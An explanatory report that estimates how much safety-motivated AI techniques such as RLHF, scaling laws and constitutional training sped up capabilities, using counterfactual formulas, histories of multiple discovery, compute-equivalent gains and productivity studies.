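# How much did safety-motivated techniques accelerate AI capabilities?

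## The question and the quantities involved

Several of the methods behind today's AI systems came wholly or partly from researchers who wanted to make AI safe. Their field, AI safety, studies how to prevent harm from AI systems, especially future ones more capable than people. For some years its members have argued about whether their own work may have brought powerful AI closer, since methods that make AI better behaved also tend to make it more useful. Estimates of how much closer vary widely. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the best known of these methods at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, estimates his own effect at a few days. Critics' estimates run to months or years. Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, argues that safety researchers played a major part in advancing AI over the past decade. One commenter disputed Ngo's account of their motives but accepted that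 the safety community as a whole could have sped up AI by at most 24 to 48 months.

These figures contradict each other less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Christiano was estimating the effect of one person over a few years, while the commenter had a whole community in mind.

Three techniques come up repeatedly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was the first to reach a mass audience. It starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. People compare the model's answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Developers then adjust the base model until its answers score well with the reward model.

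Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's error from its size, the amount of training data and the computing power, or "compute", used to train it. A company can use them to estimate how much better a larger model would perform before paying to train it.

Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, developed constitutional training. An AI judges and revises answers according to a written list of principles, and this AI feedback replaces part of the human feedback.

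All three are arguably safety-motivated techniques, meaning methods whose developers gave reducing harm from AI as a main reason for the work, regardless of how the methods were later used. The quantity in dispute is their counterfactual acceleration, or how much earlier a given level of AI capability arrived than it would have without the work. This quantity does not measure whether the earlier arrival was good or bad, or how fast progress was afterward. A commenter on Ngo's essay points out that work can bring a capability forward yet slow progress in the following months, because less spare compute is left to exploit. People in the field call such unused potential an overhang. Someone who cares mainly about having time to study dangerous systems once they exist could therefore defend the work even if it caused a large acceleration.

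### What counts as capability

"Capability" has at least three meanings in this argument, and people switch between them. It can mean what a model is able to do at all, such as solve an equation or find a bug in a program. It can mean usability, or how easily an ordinary person can get the model to do those things. It can also mean commercial appeal, or the customers and investment the model attracts. A company that offers an existing model through a free chat window changes its usability and probably its commercial appeal, but not its underlying ability.

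In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) consider only general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision-making in typical environments. A researcher who sets out to improve some measure of safety may also make the model more capable, and they call this unplanned gain a capabilities externality. One of their examples is learning from user preferences. Users prefer smarter models, so training a model to please users on summaries, questions and code may also make it smarter.

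Some evidence suggests that ability and usability are hard to separate. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen standard tests of knowledge and reasoning to extract the single factor that best accounted for the differences between the models (about 71% of the variation). They then compared each model's rank on this factor with its rank on tests of human preference. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which an AI judge grades answers to 80 multi-part questions, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two anonymous models. Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so the preference tests behaved much like further tests of ability.

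This is weaker evidence about RLHF than it first appears, because the models differed in size and training, and the preference scores followed training compute just as closely (0.80 and 0.62). People prefer the output of bigger models, but that doesn't show that training a model on human preferences makes it more capable. Testing that would require comparing versions of the same base model with and without preference training.

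### From technique to further progress

A technique can speed up AI development without adding much to what any one model can do. If it changes a model in a way that makes a new product possible or improves an existing one, that product brings in users and investors, whose money pays for the chips and researchers needed to build the next models.

Much of the disagreement comes from people arguing about different links. Christiano's claim that "imitation learning works nearly as well" as RLHF is about the first link, from technique to model. He means that training the model on examples of good answers, which is called imitation learning or supervised fine-tuning, would have produced a model nearly as good. A remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is about the next link, from model to product. Ngo quotes him as saying of an early DeepMind chatbot, "You needed RLHF to build a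 real chatbot." The two claims could both be true. If a company won't release a product until its behaviour reaches some threshold, a modest improvement in the model can determine whether the product is released.

Ngo also describes the launch of ChatGPT as having sent many billions of dollars into the field. Estimating RLHF's effect on capabilities from that investment requires knowing how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF and how much progress the money bought. Another commenter on the essay holds that chip manufacturing is already at capacity, so extra money cannot bring more or better hardware soon. If so, some of the investment only bids up prices.

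Scaling laws enter the chain at a different place. They change what people expect a larger model to achieve, rather than improving a model as a training method does, and so they influence decisions to invest, possibly before any product exists. Ngo credits OpenAI's paper on them with doing much to alert academic researchers to the possibility of AI with general, human-like abilities. Constitutional training again acts near the beginning of the chain, where it reduces the human labour needed to make a model presentable. A single measure of "capability gained" would describe these different effects poorly.

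### The basic formula

A rough calculation needs only two numbers. One is the replacement lag, the time until someone else would have produced the same technique or an equally good substitute. The other is the share of progress during that time that depended on the technique.

**time gained = replacement lag × share of progress that depended on the technique**

Suppose a technique accounts for 10% of the rate of progress and its inventors find it 12 months before anyone else would have. In the actual world, AI makes 12 months' worth of progress in that time. In the comparison world, which lacks the technique, AI progresses at 90% of that speed and makes 10.8 months' worth. Then somebody else finds the technique, both worlds progress at the same speed again, and the comparison world stays 1.2 months behind. Finding the technique a year early therefore accelerated AI by about 1.2 months.

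The gain depends on what the 10% is a percentage of. If the technique adds 10% to the slower speed, progress runs at 1.1 times that speed, and a year's head start gains about 1.1 months. If the 10% is a share of the faster speed, the gain is 1.2 months. This difference is trivial, but it is large for a technique that doubles the speed of progress. Half of the faster speed then depends on the technique, so a year's head start gains six months, not twelve.

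Under the formula, the gain also cannot exceed the replacement lag, even if all progress would have stopped without the technique. Anyone who credits a single technique with a four-year gain must therefore believe either that nobody else would have found a substitute for at least four years, or that early progress speeds up later progress in a way the formula leaves out.

Christiano's defence of his work makes claims about both the share and the lag. On the share, he expects the incidental contribution of safety research to be "a small part of total progress". On the lag, he calls it "increasingly overdetermined" that others would have developed RLHF as its commercial value grew. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a reply from critics, quotes both remarks. It says the general argument that pushing capabilities matters little if others will soon do the same is dangerous, because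 the downsides are much greater than they may appear. Under the formula, a short lag makes the gain small but not zero, and whether a small gain is tolerable is a separate question.

Its main assumption is that the technique raises the speed of progress for as long as one side has it and the other lacks it. Some techniques look more like a one-time improvement. For example, a technique might make every model better by an amount equal to two months of progress, and others might have found it a year later. AI would be two months ahead of where it would otherwise have been for most of that year, but the lead would disappear once the others found the technique. Capabilities reached after that would arrive no earlier than they would have without the head start. A one-time improvement has a lasting effect only if it leads to something else in the meantime, such as a better product attracting money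 that pays for faster research. This is why the later links of the chain matter so much for RLHF.

A gap could grow or shrink over time. In what Ngo calls the most basic model of progress, doing things earlier lets people do more later, so an initial lead compounds. According to the overhang argument, compute and untapped model ability accumulate while a technique is missing, so the slower world catches up quickly once it has the technique. The formula keeps the gap constant as a starting point, and anyone whose estimate departs from it should state which effect they are adding.

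### Without whom?

The replacement lag depends on who else could have done the work. Christiano's figure is for a scenario in which he is absent but his colleagues are still working. According to Ngo, those colleagues included Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and Geoffrey Irving, both of whom worked on RLHF at OpenAI. With them still there, the lag is probably short.

Without the whole OpenAI team, someone elsewhere would have had to do the work. DeepMind is an obvious candidate, since Ngo, Jan Leike and a colleague on its safety team were already working in 2019 on using human feedback to make simulated characters follow instructions. Ngo's main objection to the claim that someone else would have done it is that the likeliest "someone else" was usually another safety researcher, who justified the work in the same way. He notes that safety people were deeply involved in all three of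 the ChatGPT-like systems that companies developed in 2022. Without any safety researchers, the work would have fallen to researchers with other motives, and the lag may have been much longer.

Adding up the effects that members of the safety community report for themselves does not give the community's total effect. Suppose two safety teams are working on a technique worth 10% of the rate of progress. The first finds it, the second would have found it three months later, and nobody outside the safety community would have found it for two years. Without the first team, AI would arrive about nine days (0.3 months) later. Removing only the second team would change nothing, but removing both would delay AI by 2.4 months. The first team can truthfully report a tiny effect and the second none, so the two reports add up to an eighth of the teams' combined effect.

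The estimate also depends on whether the same companies would exist without safety researchers. Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, observes in the discussion under Ngo's essay that work which makes products better behaved is often interchangeable with other development work, because a company can assign it to researchers who have no particular interest in safety. That would keep the lag fairly short even without any safety researchers, at least once a company has a product to sell. But Shane Legg had given talks warning about the risks of AI before he co-founded DeepMind, and a world that never had people like him may lack DeepMind too. An estimate that includes the loss of such companies is no longer about techniques. The narrower comparison keeps the people and the companies and removes only the safety work, but it still requires an assumption about what the researchers did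 instead. If they had built larger models, removing their safety work might have made AI arrive sooner.

### Who counts as safety-motivated

To remove all safety-motivated work from the comparison world, one must be able to recognise it. Ren and colleagues write that research from safety teams or famous safety researchers often gets the safety label by default, even when it is "one reframing and a new author list away" from looking like an ordinary capabilities paper. They call this "safety by association". They add that companies seeking good publicity and researchers seeking grants have reason to present gains in ability as gains in safety. Their evidence is about benchmarks, and they did not count how often papers are mislabelled, but the history of RLHF has cases that fit their description.

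One is WebGPT, an OpenAI project from 2021 that let a language model browse the internet. Ngo, who was at the company, remembers its leader John Schulman presenting it as safety work, arguing roughly that a model that can look things up will be more honest. This attracted several researchers who cared about safety. The project became a direct forerunner of ChatGPT. Another OpenAI researcher recalls telling those involved at the time that the justification was poor. WebGPT arguably counts as safety-motivated under the definition above, which goes by the reasons developers gave, although the work itself looks like product development.

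Ngo suggests sorting research by its distance from the problem, though he admits that the scheme is blunt. The closest work directly tackles the hard parts of making AI safe. The next group, where he puts Christiano's work at OpenAI, aims to make that research possible. The third group aims to help the people in the second, and includes Amodei's effort to build larger language models so that there would be something worth giving feedback to. With each step away from the problem, the total acceleration grows and safety accounts for less of it. The larger models also don't fit the idea of a capabilities externality well, because greater capability was the purpose of building them.

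The label affects the formula twice, by determining which work to remove and who remains to replace it. Schulman is again hard to classify, because he co-wrote an early and influential paper on AI safety problems but spent most of his time on reinforcement learning in general. If he counts as an ordinary AI researcher, he is a strong candidate to have developed something like RLHF for chatbots without the safety community. If he counts as part of that community, the comparison world excludes him too, and the replacement lag gets longer.

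## Tracing a technique through papers, laboratories and products

Nobody can observe a replacement lag directly, because it depends on what would have happened without the original work. Estimates start from publication dates, citations, company documents and the memories of those involved. Historians and economists have also tried to measure how often a second inventor was close behind the first.

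### Four dates

An adoption timeline lists four dates: the first paper, the first independent equivalent, the first use by a laboratory with no link to the authors, and the first product. Suppose a safety team publishes a technique, and a team that has never heard of it publishes an equivalent 18 months later. An unconnected laboratory reads the original paper and uses the technique 24 months after that paper's publication, and a company sells a product built with the technique at 48 months.

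The 18 months are an upper limit on the replacement lag, because the second team would have published when it did even without the first. The lag could be shorter, since a third team may have dropped the same idea on seeing the first paper. The 24 months don't limit the lag, because they measure how long it takes to read, believe and copy a result. Copying time is still useful to know, because a laboratory that copies a technique within weeks already had the staff and computing power for it and lacked only the idea or the confidence that it would work.

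The product date matters if the technique sped up AI mainly by attracting money. In the example, the product appears 48 months after the first paper. If the company needed all 48 months to turn the technique into a product, waiting for the replacement would have delayed the product by 18 months. If the company was waiting for larger models to become affordable, the replacement would have been ready in time and the product would have appeared on the same day. The recorded dates are the same in both cases, so a timeline is only useful with some knowledge of what held the product back.

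It is hard to establish that a laboratory developed a technique independently. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* gives the example of Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock, who both developed processes for vulcanising rubber. Hancock apparently began only after he obtained a sample of Goodyear's rubber and worked out how it was made, so without Goodyear he might not have developed a process at all. A laboratory whose researchers have read a paper is in Hancock's position even if they write all their own code, because they know that the approach works.

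A team that starts independently may be influenced by a rival's paper before it finishes. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied biologists racing to work out the structure of the same protein. Teams that had done their first experiments but not finished when a rival published took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams whose rival published at the very end of the race. They also broadened their projects and were more likely to build on the winner's findings. The gap between two teams' dates can therefore overstate or understate how much later the second team would have finished on its own. If losing slowed the second team down, the gap is too long but is still a valid upper limit. If the winner's paper helped the second team, the gap may be too short to serve as an upper limit.

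Choosing the first date takes judgement too. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, points out that scientists often publish a finding that nobody notices until someone else finds it again. For such a technique, the first date should be that of the version people took up. The choice also depends on what counts as an equivalent. Bell Labs went to patent the transistor in 1948, but the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had filed a patent for a similar idea in 1926. He probably never built the device, and the materials of the time would almost certainly not have allowed it. Potter therefore separates plausible descriptions from serious attempts, and serious attempts from successes or near-successes. The same distinction is useful in AI, where a proposal, a demonstration on a toy problem and a working version in a large model may be years apart.

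### Citations

Citation tracing follows a technique through the papers that cite it. Many citations only list related work in an introduction, and the experiments would have been the same without them. A citation shows real dependence when the researchers used the cited algorithm, code or data. A raw count mixes both kinds, so separating them requires reading the papers and judging, for each citation, whether the researchers could have done the work without it.

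Citation counts also reflect fame. Hill and Stein found that when a prestigious laboratory narrowly beat a little-known one to a protein structure, it received 65% of the two papers' combined citations, while a little-known laboratory that came first received only 46%. A famous safety team could likewise collect most of the citations for an idea that an obscure group also had.

AI poses a further problem because researchers post their papers online before formal publication. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports a search for simultaneous discoveries among papers from ICLR, a leading AI conference. The search began with 483,809 pairs of papers that appeared in the same year, had no authors in common and were followed by similar work. Filtering left 162 pairs, only four of which were on the same topic. Simultaneous discovery thus looked about ten times rarer than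 in physics. One explanation in the study is that a team that sees a rival's draft online before publishing will cite it, which makes the team's own paper look like a follow-up instead of a parallel discovery.

*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) describes a similar fault in the disruption index, a common measure of whether a paper replaced earlier work or extended it. If two papers report the same breakthrough at the same time and one cites the other, the index can hide that the breakthrough was simultaneous. A citation trail in AI may therefore make the replacement lag look longer than it was. The opposite error occurs when people use a technique without citing it, for instance because they learned it from a colleague who changed employers or because their company publishes nothing.

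No published study appears to have measured how often capability papers cite safety papers, let alone how many of those citations reflect real dependence on the safety work. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) analysed the safety literature and found a significant increase in research activity since 2015. Ren and colleagues compared scores on safety and capability tests, which does not show who used whose methods. Anyone counting these citations would first have to decide which papers were safety papers, which raises the labelling problem again.

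### Company documents and recollections

Papers are a poorer guide once a technique is inside a company, so a product-integration history draws instead on technical reports, system cards (documents that describe a model's tests and safeguards), code and interviews. A technical report may name a training method without revealing how much it helped or what else the company tried. System cards deal mainly with risk, so safety methods feature prominently in them regardless of how much they improved the model's ability. Shared code is strong evidence of dependence, since copied files can be matched line by line. But companies keep much of their code private, and matching files can't detect a method that a team rebuilt from a paper.

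Interviews can fill these gaps, but the people who know most usually have a stake in the story. Merton's rule of thumb was that when a biographer says a scientist cared little about being first, there is a reasonable chance that a fight over priority follows a few pages later. John Fulton's biography of Harvey Cushing quotes Cushing's remark that the surgeon William Halsted was indifferent to priority. Some twenty pages later, it quotes a letter in which Halsted claimed to have anticipated a rival's work by five or six years. Sigmund Freud told an American audience in 1909 that Josef Breuer deserved the credit for creating psychoanalysis, but in 1914 he concluded that he must be the true originator himself, so an interviewer would have heard a different history in each of those years.

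Unlike Merton's scientists, who mostly wanted more credit, some people in AI safety have reason to want less. A researcher worried about having sped up a dangerous technology may prefer to remember that others were close behind, while a company proud of its safety work may prefer to credit it with a large part of a product's success. Christiano's estimate of a few days is about his own work, and Ngo's account of WebGPT rests partly on his memory of how a colleague presented the project. Either may be accurate, but both need checking against documents from the time.

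Researchers can also misjudge how close their rivals are. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists how likely it was that a competitor would beat them between submitting a paper and publishing it. The average answer was 27%, but the true figure was about 3%. Structural biology is secretive, so they had to guess what competitors were doing. AI researchers may know more about one another's work, but anyone claiming that someone else was about to develop the same technique still needs to say who and when.

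### How often discoveries coincide

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Michaël Bikard writes in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, that critics attacked the list for being vague about what counts as the same idea. Merton's 1961 collection had 264 cases from 1600 to 1950, according to *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025), and a later one by Simonton had 1,434. Merton concluded that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", as quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. Similarly, the legal scholar Mark Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that separate teams invent almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time.

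Some of the coincidences are very close. Potter notes that Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the patent office within hours of each other in 1876. In one of the races Hill and Stein studied, a Californian team and a Dutch team submitted nearly identical models of the same protein complex one week apart, and the models became public two months apart.

But a list of coincidences cannot show how common they are, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. Merton saw part of this in 1963, when he wrote that "inevitability" holds only under poorly understood conditions, since historians know who solved a problem but rarely how many others tried and failed. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to calculate a rate. The table compares them with Hill and Stein's final figure and Potter's own count.

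| Evidence | What counted as a coincidence | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of 1,947 scientists, 1966 | Someone had already beaten the scientist to the result of a current project | 1.2%, or roughly 2.5% over a whole project | Clancy |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Two or more teams finished before the winner's result became public | About 5% of projects | Hill and Stein |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | More than one paper introduced the term in the same year | 5.6% of terms | Clancy |
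| Biomedical papers | Later papers often cite the two side by side | About 0.03% of papers | Clancy |
| US patents, 1998–2014 | The patent office ruled on who had invented first | About 0.02% of patents | Clancy |
| 190 major inventions, 1800–1970 | More than one inventor succeeded or nearly did | 38% of inventions | Potter |

The highest figure is nearly two thousand times the lowest, mostly because the samples differ. Potter began with a Wikipedia list of inventions that changed history, and important problems attract more people. Hill and Stein argue in *Race to the Bottom* that the most promising projects draw the most competitors, and Clancy reports that the busiest group of similar proteins in their data received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Potter's list is also skewed towards inventions with well-documented histories, which make rivals easier to find.

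The figure for biomedical papers errs in the other direction. Bikard used an algorithm to find 10,927 "idea twins", pairs of papers that later authors cite together in the same brackets. Each paper needs at least five citations, and at least three papers with accessible text must cite the two together. The algorithm misses cases where the losing team gave up or the winner took nearly all the credit. Clancy calculated the figure by dividing the number of pairs by all 29.3 million papers in the database, most of which may never have had a chance to qualify.

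Hill and Stein's sample largely avoids this problem. Journals require biologists to deposit a finished structure in a shared database, which keeps it secret until publication, so the database includes completed projects that were never published. Of 67,297 projects, 3,279 (about 5%) were in such races, though this count leaves out teams that were still working when the winner's result came out. Ties are easy to recognise because a protein structure has one right answer, and it is safe to assume the teams worked independently because 80% of the biologists surveyed rarely or never circulate drafts. AI researchers choose among many possible solutions and often publish drafts immediately, so the 5% rate can't be assumed to hold in AI.

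The evidence on AI itself conflicts. The ICLR study found almost no twins, but *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) lists 14 features of AI system design that different groups invented independently at least three times. One is attention, a mechanism that lets a model weigh the parts of its input differently. The study counts five separate origins for attention, or four under a stricter test that requires different fields of application and no shared authors. Even under that test, one group could still have read another's paper. The list also includes only features with three or more origins, so it doesn't show how often independent invention happens.

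Part of the conflict is about how similar two discoveries must be to count as multiples. *Is Science Inevitable?* uses a loose standard, "functional equivalence", which counts independent papers as multiples if they displace the same earlier work. This standard suits estimates of the replacement lag better than a search for identical ideas, because a different method that did the same job could have replaced the original.

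### From coincidence to replacement lag

Clancy shows how the lag could be estimated from the rate at which people independently publish the same idea. If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea in any given year is *p*, the chance that nobody else has published it after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2 to 3%, roughly the rate he takes from the academic studies, that chance is 54 to 67% after 20 years. If *p* is 10% for important ideas, the chance falls to 12%.

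Even if *p*, the chance that a replacement appears in a given year, is 10%, it takes about six and a half years before one is more likely than not to have appeared. Even odds within one year would require a *p* of 50%. That may be reasonable for a technique that several well-funded companies need, but the general literature on coincidences does not establish it. The chance is also unlikely to stay constant, since it may rise as computers improve and more people take up the problem, or fall as the field moves on to other things.

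Clancy thinks the ideas most at risk of a long delay are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people look for them. Potter is less worried because his list includes discoveries of that kind, such as electrical induction, and the overall rate of multiples was still high. He calls this weak evidence, since he did not compare those discoveries with the rest.

Once a technique is published, people stop looking for it, which hides much of the evidence about whether they would have found it themselves. Wars provide partial evidence because they separate research communities. Clancy describes research on the First World War, when the share of citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85% and the two sides' topics drifted further apart each year. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians also developed different specialities. The Harvard mathematician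 Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years, and had asked every American who might know the answer, before he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. Separated communities evidently do not always find the same things, but companies selling similar products have much more reason to converge than mathematicians, who choose their own problems.

The lag is harder to estimate if we imagine removing a whole group of researchers. Merton argued that other scientists would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken many of them to do so. The same may apply to a productive safety team. Outsiders might plausibly have replaced any one of its techniques within a year, but if the same few people would probably have had to replace them all, they could not have done everything at once. Separate estimates for each technique would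 then understate the delay from losing the team.

All of this evidence helps estimate the replacement lag, but it doesn't measure the other number in the formula, the share of progress that depended on the technique. A method can appear in every important paper and every successful product and still have made the models only slightly better. In the earlier example, a year's head start gained 1.2 months. If only a hundredth of progress had depended on the technique, the same head start would have gained less than four days, and the dates, citations and product histories could have been the same.

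## Measuring the size of a technique's effect

The most direct way to measure a technique's contribution is an ablation. Researchers train one model with the technique and one without it, keep everything else the same, and compare their scores. The result might be a gain of eight percentage points on a mathematics test. There is no obvious way to convert that gain into months of progress, and it is hard to compare with a gain in translation, for example.

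### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such results into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* scores 50%, and the same model with the technique scores 60%. If a model without the technique would need compute *C′* to reach 60%, then:

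**compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C**

In one example, a language model writes many solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second model, the checker, picks the one to submit. The success rate was 52% with a checker trained only on whether final answers were right. Training the checker on people's marks for every step added about 8 percentage points. With the simpler kind of checker, a larger model that used roughly 200 times the training compute reached 72%, which is 20 points higher. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, an 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200 to the power of 8/20, or about 8.

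Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments themselves, and where the papers they used covered too few models for this calculation, as many did, they give a lower limit. For example, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a checker did better on school mathematics than a 175-billion-parameter version without one. The larger version took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the checker's gain was more than 26.

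The table gives their figures for methods that involve fine-tuning, all from papers published between 2021 and 2023.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra compute, as a share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| Showing a model how people use a web browser (WebGPT) | About 13 on long-form questions | 0.01% |
| Checker trained on final answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% |
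| Checker trained on every step | About 8 over the simpler checker | 0.001% |
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | 0.1% |
| Training on carefully cleaned scientific papers | More than 67 on hard mathematics; about 5 on easier tests | 10% |
| Imitating a stronger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% |
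| Training on coding puzzles the model wrote and solved | More than 22 on a coding test | 0.04% |
| Supervised fine-tuning plus RLHF (InstructGPT) | More than 3,900 on raters' preferences; more than 130 on three other tests; none on many others | 0.31% |

The extra computing was cheap, so its cost would not have kept other laboratories from using these methods for long. The last column excludes labour, though, and training the step-by-step checker took about 800,000 human judgements.

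Converting a gain into time requires a growth rate for compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, an eightfold increase takes about 18 months. If better algorithms also tripled the value of each unit of compute every year, it would take ten months. These figures are the lead a step-by-step checker would give its developer on similar mathematics problems until others had one, not the acceleration of AI as a whole.

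InstructGPT shows how large that mistake can be. The same calculation gives nearly six years when based on raters' preferences and zero when based on many other tests. Davidson and colleagues call the preference figure overly optimistic because InstructGPT was trained specifically to give answers that raters prefer.

A large gain can also mean that extra compute hardly helps on the chosen test. Davidson and colleagues got a gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics test by fitting a curve to the results for a method that combined cleaned scientific papers with a vote among many answers. They concede that some of their estimates look implausibly high. Inventors may also pick tests on which their method does well. A gain measured in a small model may grow or shrink in a larger one. It isn't safe to multiply the gains of several methods, because two methods may correct the same weakness.

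The choice of comparison model matters at least as much for estimating counterfactual acceleration. A technique should be compared with whatever developers would have used instead, and most of the methods in the table have little to do with safety research. An ablation that removes a technique without replacing it will overstate the technique's counterfactual effect. The figure for the step-by-step checker compares it with the best-known alternative, a checker trained on final answers. InstructGPT's figure of 3,900 combines the gains from supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, but a company without RLHF could still have used supervised fine-tuning.

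Newer studies mostly measure algorithmic progress as a whole. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for later models that match an earlier one with less training compute or beat it with the same amount. Neither comparison separates the effect of one training method from everything else that changed between the models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which covers base model training, argues that many measured gains may come from growing compute rather than from many separate inventions. The gains also depend strongly on model scale and on the baseline.

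Nobody appears to have published figures like Davidson's for the fine-tuning methods of 2025 and 2026. The nearest evidence is an indirect finding by the research group Epoch AI that several measures of AI ability began to rise faster around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. The speed-up may be limited to fields such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The timing suggests that further training of a base model can change the pace of progress, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from safety-motivated work.

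### Correlation with general ability

Unlike ablations, which require control over how a model is trained, the test that Ren and colleagues used in *Safetywashing* needs only finished models. To extract their general factor, they rescaled the scores on each of the 12 capability tests to have the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighting that best separated the models. A model's capability score is the weighted total of its rescaled scores. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

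As with the preference tests, Ren and colleagues compared the models' order on this score with their order on each safety test. They scored every test so that a higher number meant a safer model. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.4 as low.

| Safety test | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
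|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventures | −0.50 |
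| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

QuALITY and GPQA are on the list because researchers use them to study how people could supervise models that know more than they do. About half of the safety tests that Ren and colleagues examined correlated closely with general ability, so a laboratory could raise its scores on those tests just by training a bigger model.

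This measures entanglement, meaning how far a safety score and general ability rise together across models. It doesn't show that working on the safety score makes a model more capable. For example, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration (the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy), had a 0.96 correlation with accuracy across language models, because it also rewards correct answers. But Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration well when researchers compare calibration methods on a single model. A method could therefore improve a score that is closely tied to capability without making the model more capable.

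A technique meant to improve a safety score that correlates weakly with general ability might still increase general ability as a side effect. Scaling laws did not target any safety score. The correlations also include no dates and no comparison with a world that lacked the technique, so they can't show how many months it accelerated capabilities. They are useful for deciding which techniques to examine first with an ablation.

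### Asking people

When no experiment is possible, one can ask people how much difference a technique made. Christiano's figure of a few days is one such estimate. Some of the best evidence on how far to trust these estimates comes from research on whether AI tools help programmers work faster, which is a simpler question.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran in early 2025. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on software projects that they had worked on for five years on average, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it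 had cut it by 20%. Outside experts also expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

These developers got the direction of the effect wrong even though they were judging their own recent work and had done similar tasks with and without AI. Estimating how much later powerful chatbots would have arrived without RLHF is harder, because nobody has observed that alternative. The trial doesn't show whether people would overestimate or underestimate the delay, since overrating a tool one enjoys using is different from judging the historical importance of one's own work.

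The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025. In a follow-up trial with 57 developers, METR (2026) found that AI cut working time by 18% for those who had taken part before and by 4% for new recruits, although both margins of error included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because some developers refused to join rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without it. Studying a technique by taking it away is hard once people depend on it. This problem also applies to RLHF, which Davidson and colleagues already described as standard practice in 2023.

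The wording of a question can change the answer considerably. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much AI sped up their tasks, and the median answer was 3 times. Three questions about how much more valuable AI had made their work gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR had expected a gap, because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use AI to quickly build an interactive data display that would have taken far longer by hand but may add little to the project. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

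Questions about safety techniques can mislead in a similar way. The answer to "How long would others have taken to develop RLHF?" is the replacement lag, but a listener could easily mistake it for the acceleration. A better question specifies who is missing, what they do instead and which capability is delayed. For example, an interviewer could ask, "Suppose OpenAI's safety researchers had spent 2017 to 2021 on other machine-learning work. How many months later would any company have had a model as good at programming as GPT-4?" The interviewer can then ask separately for the lag and the share of progress, and check whether their product is roughly the same number of months.

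METR used a similar check, asking about value in several ways and comparing the answers. It also recommends asking managers or productivity researchers rather than the workers. For a safety technique, the equivalent might be to ask engineers who adopted it at a rival company, since they have less reason to exaggerate or play down the inventors' role.

Researchers can also estimate an effect from records of output instead of opinions. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, inferred that AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' output. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Estimates for past safety techniques would use other records, such as training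 logs and internal test results, but would also need assumptions about how those records relate to progress.

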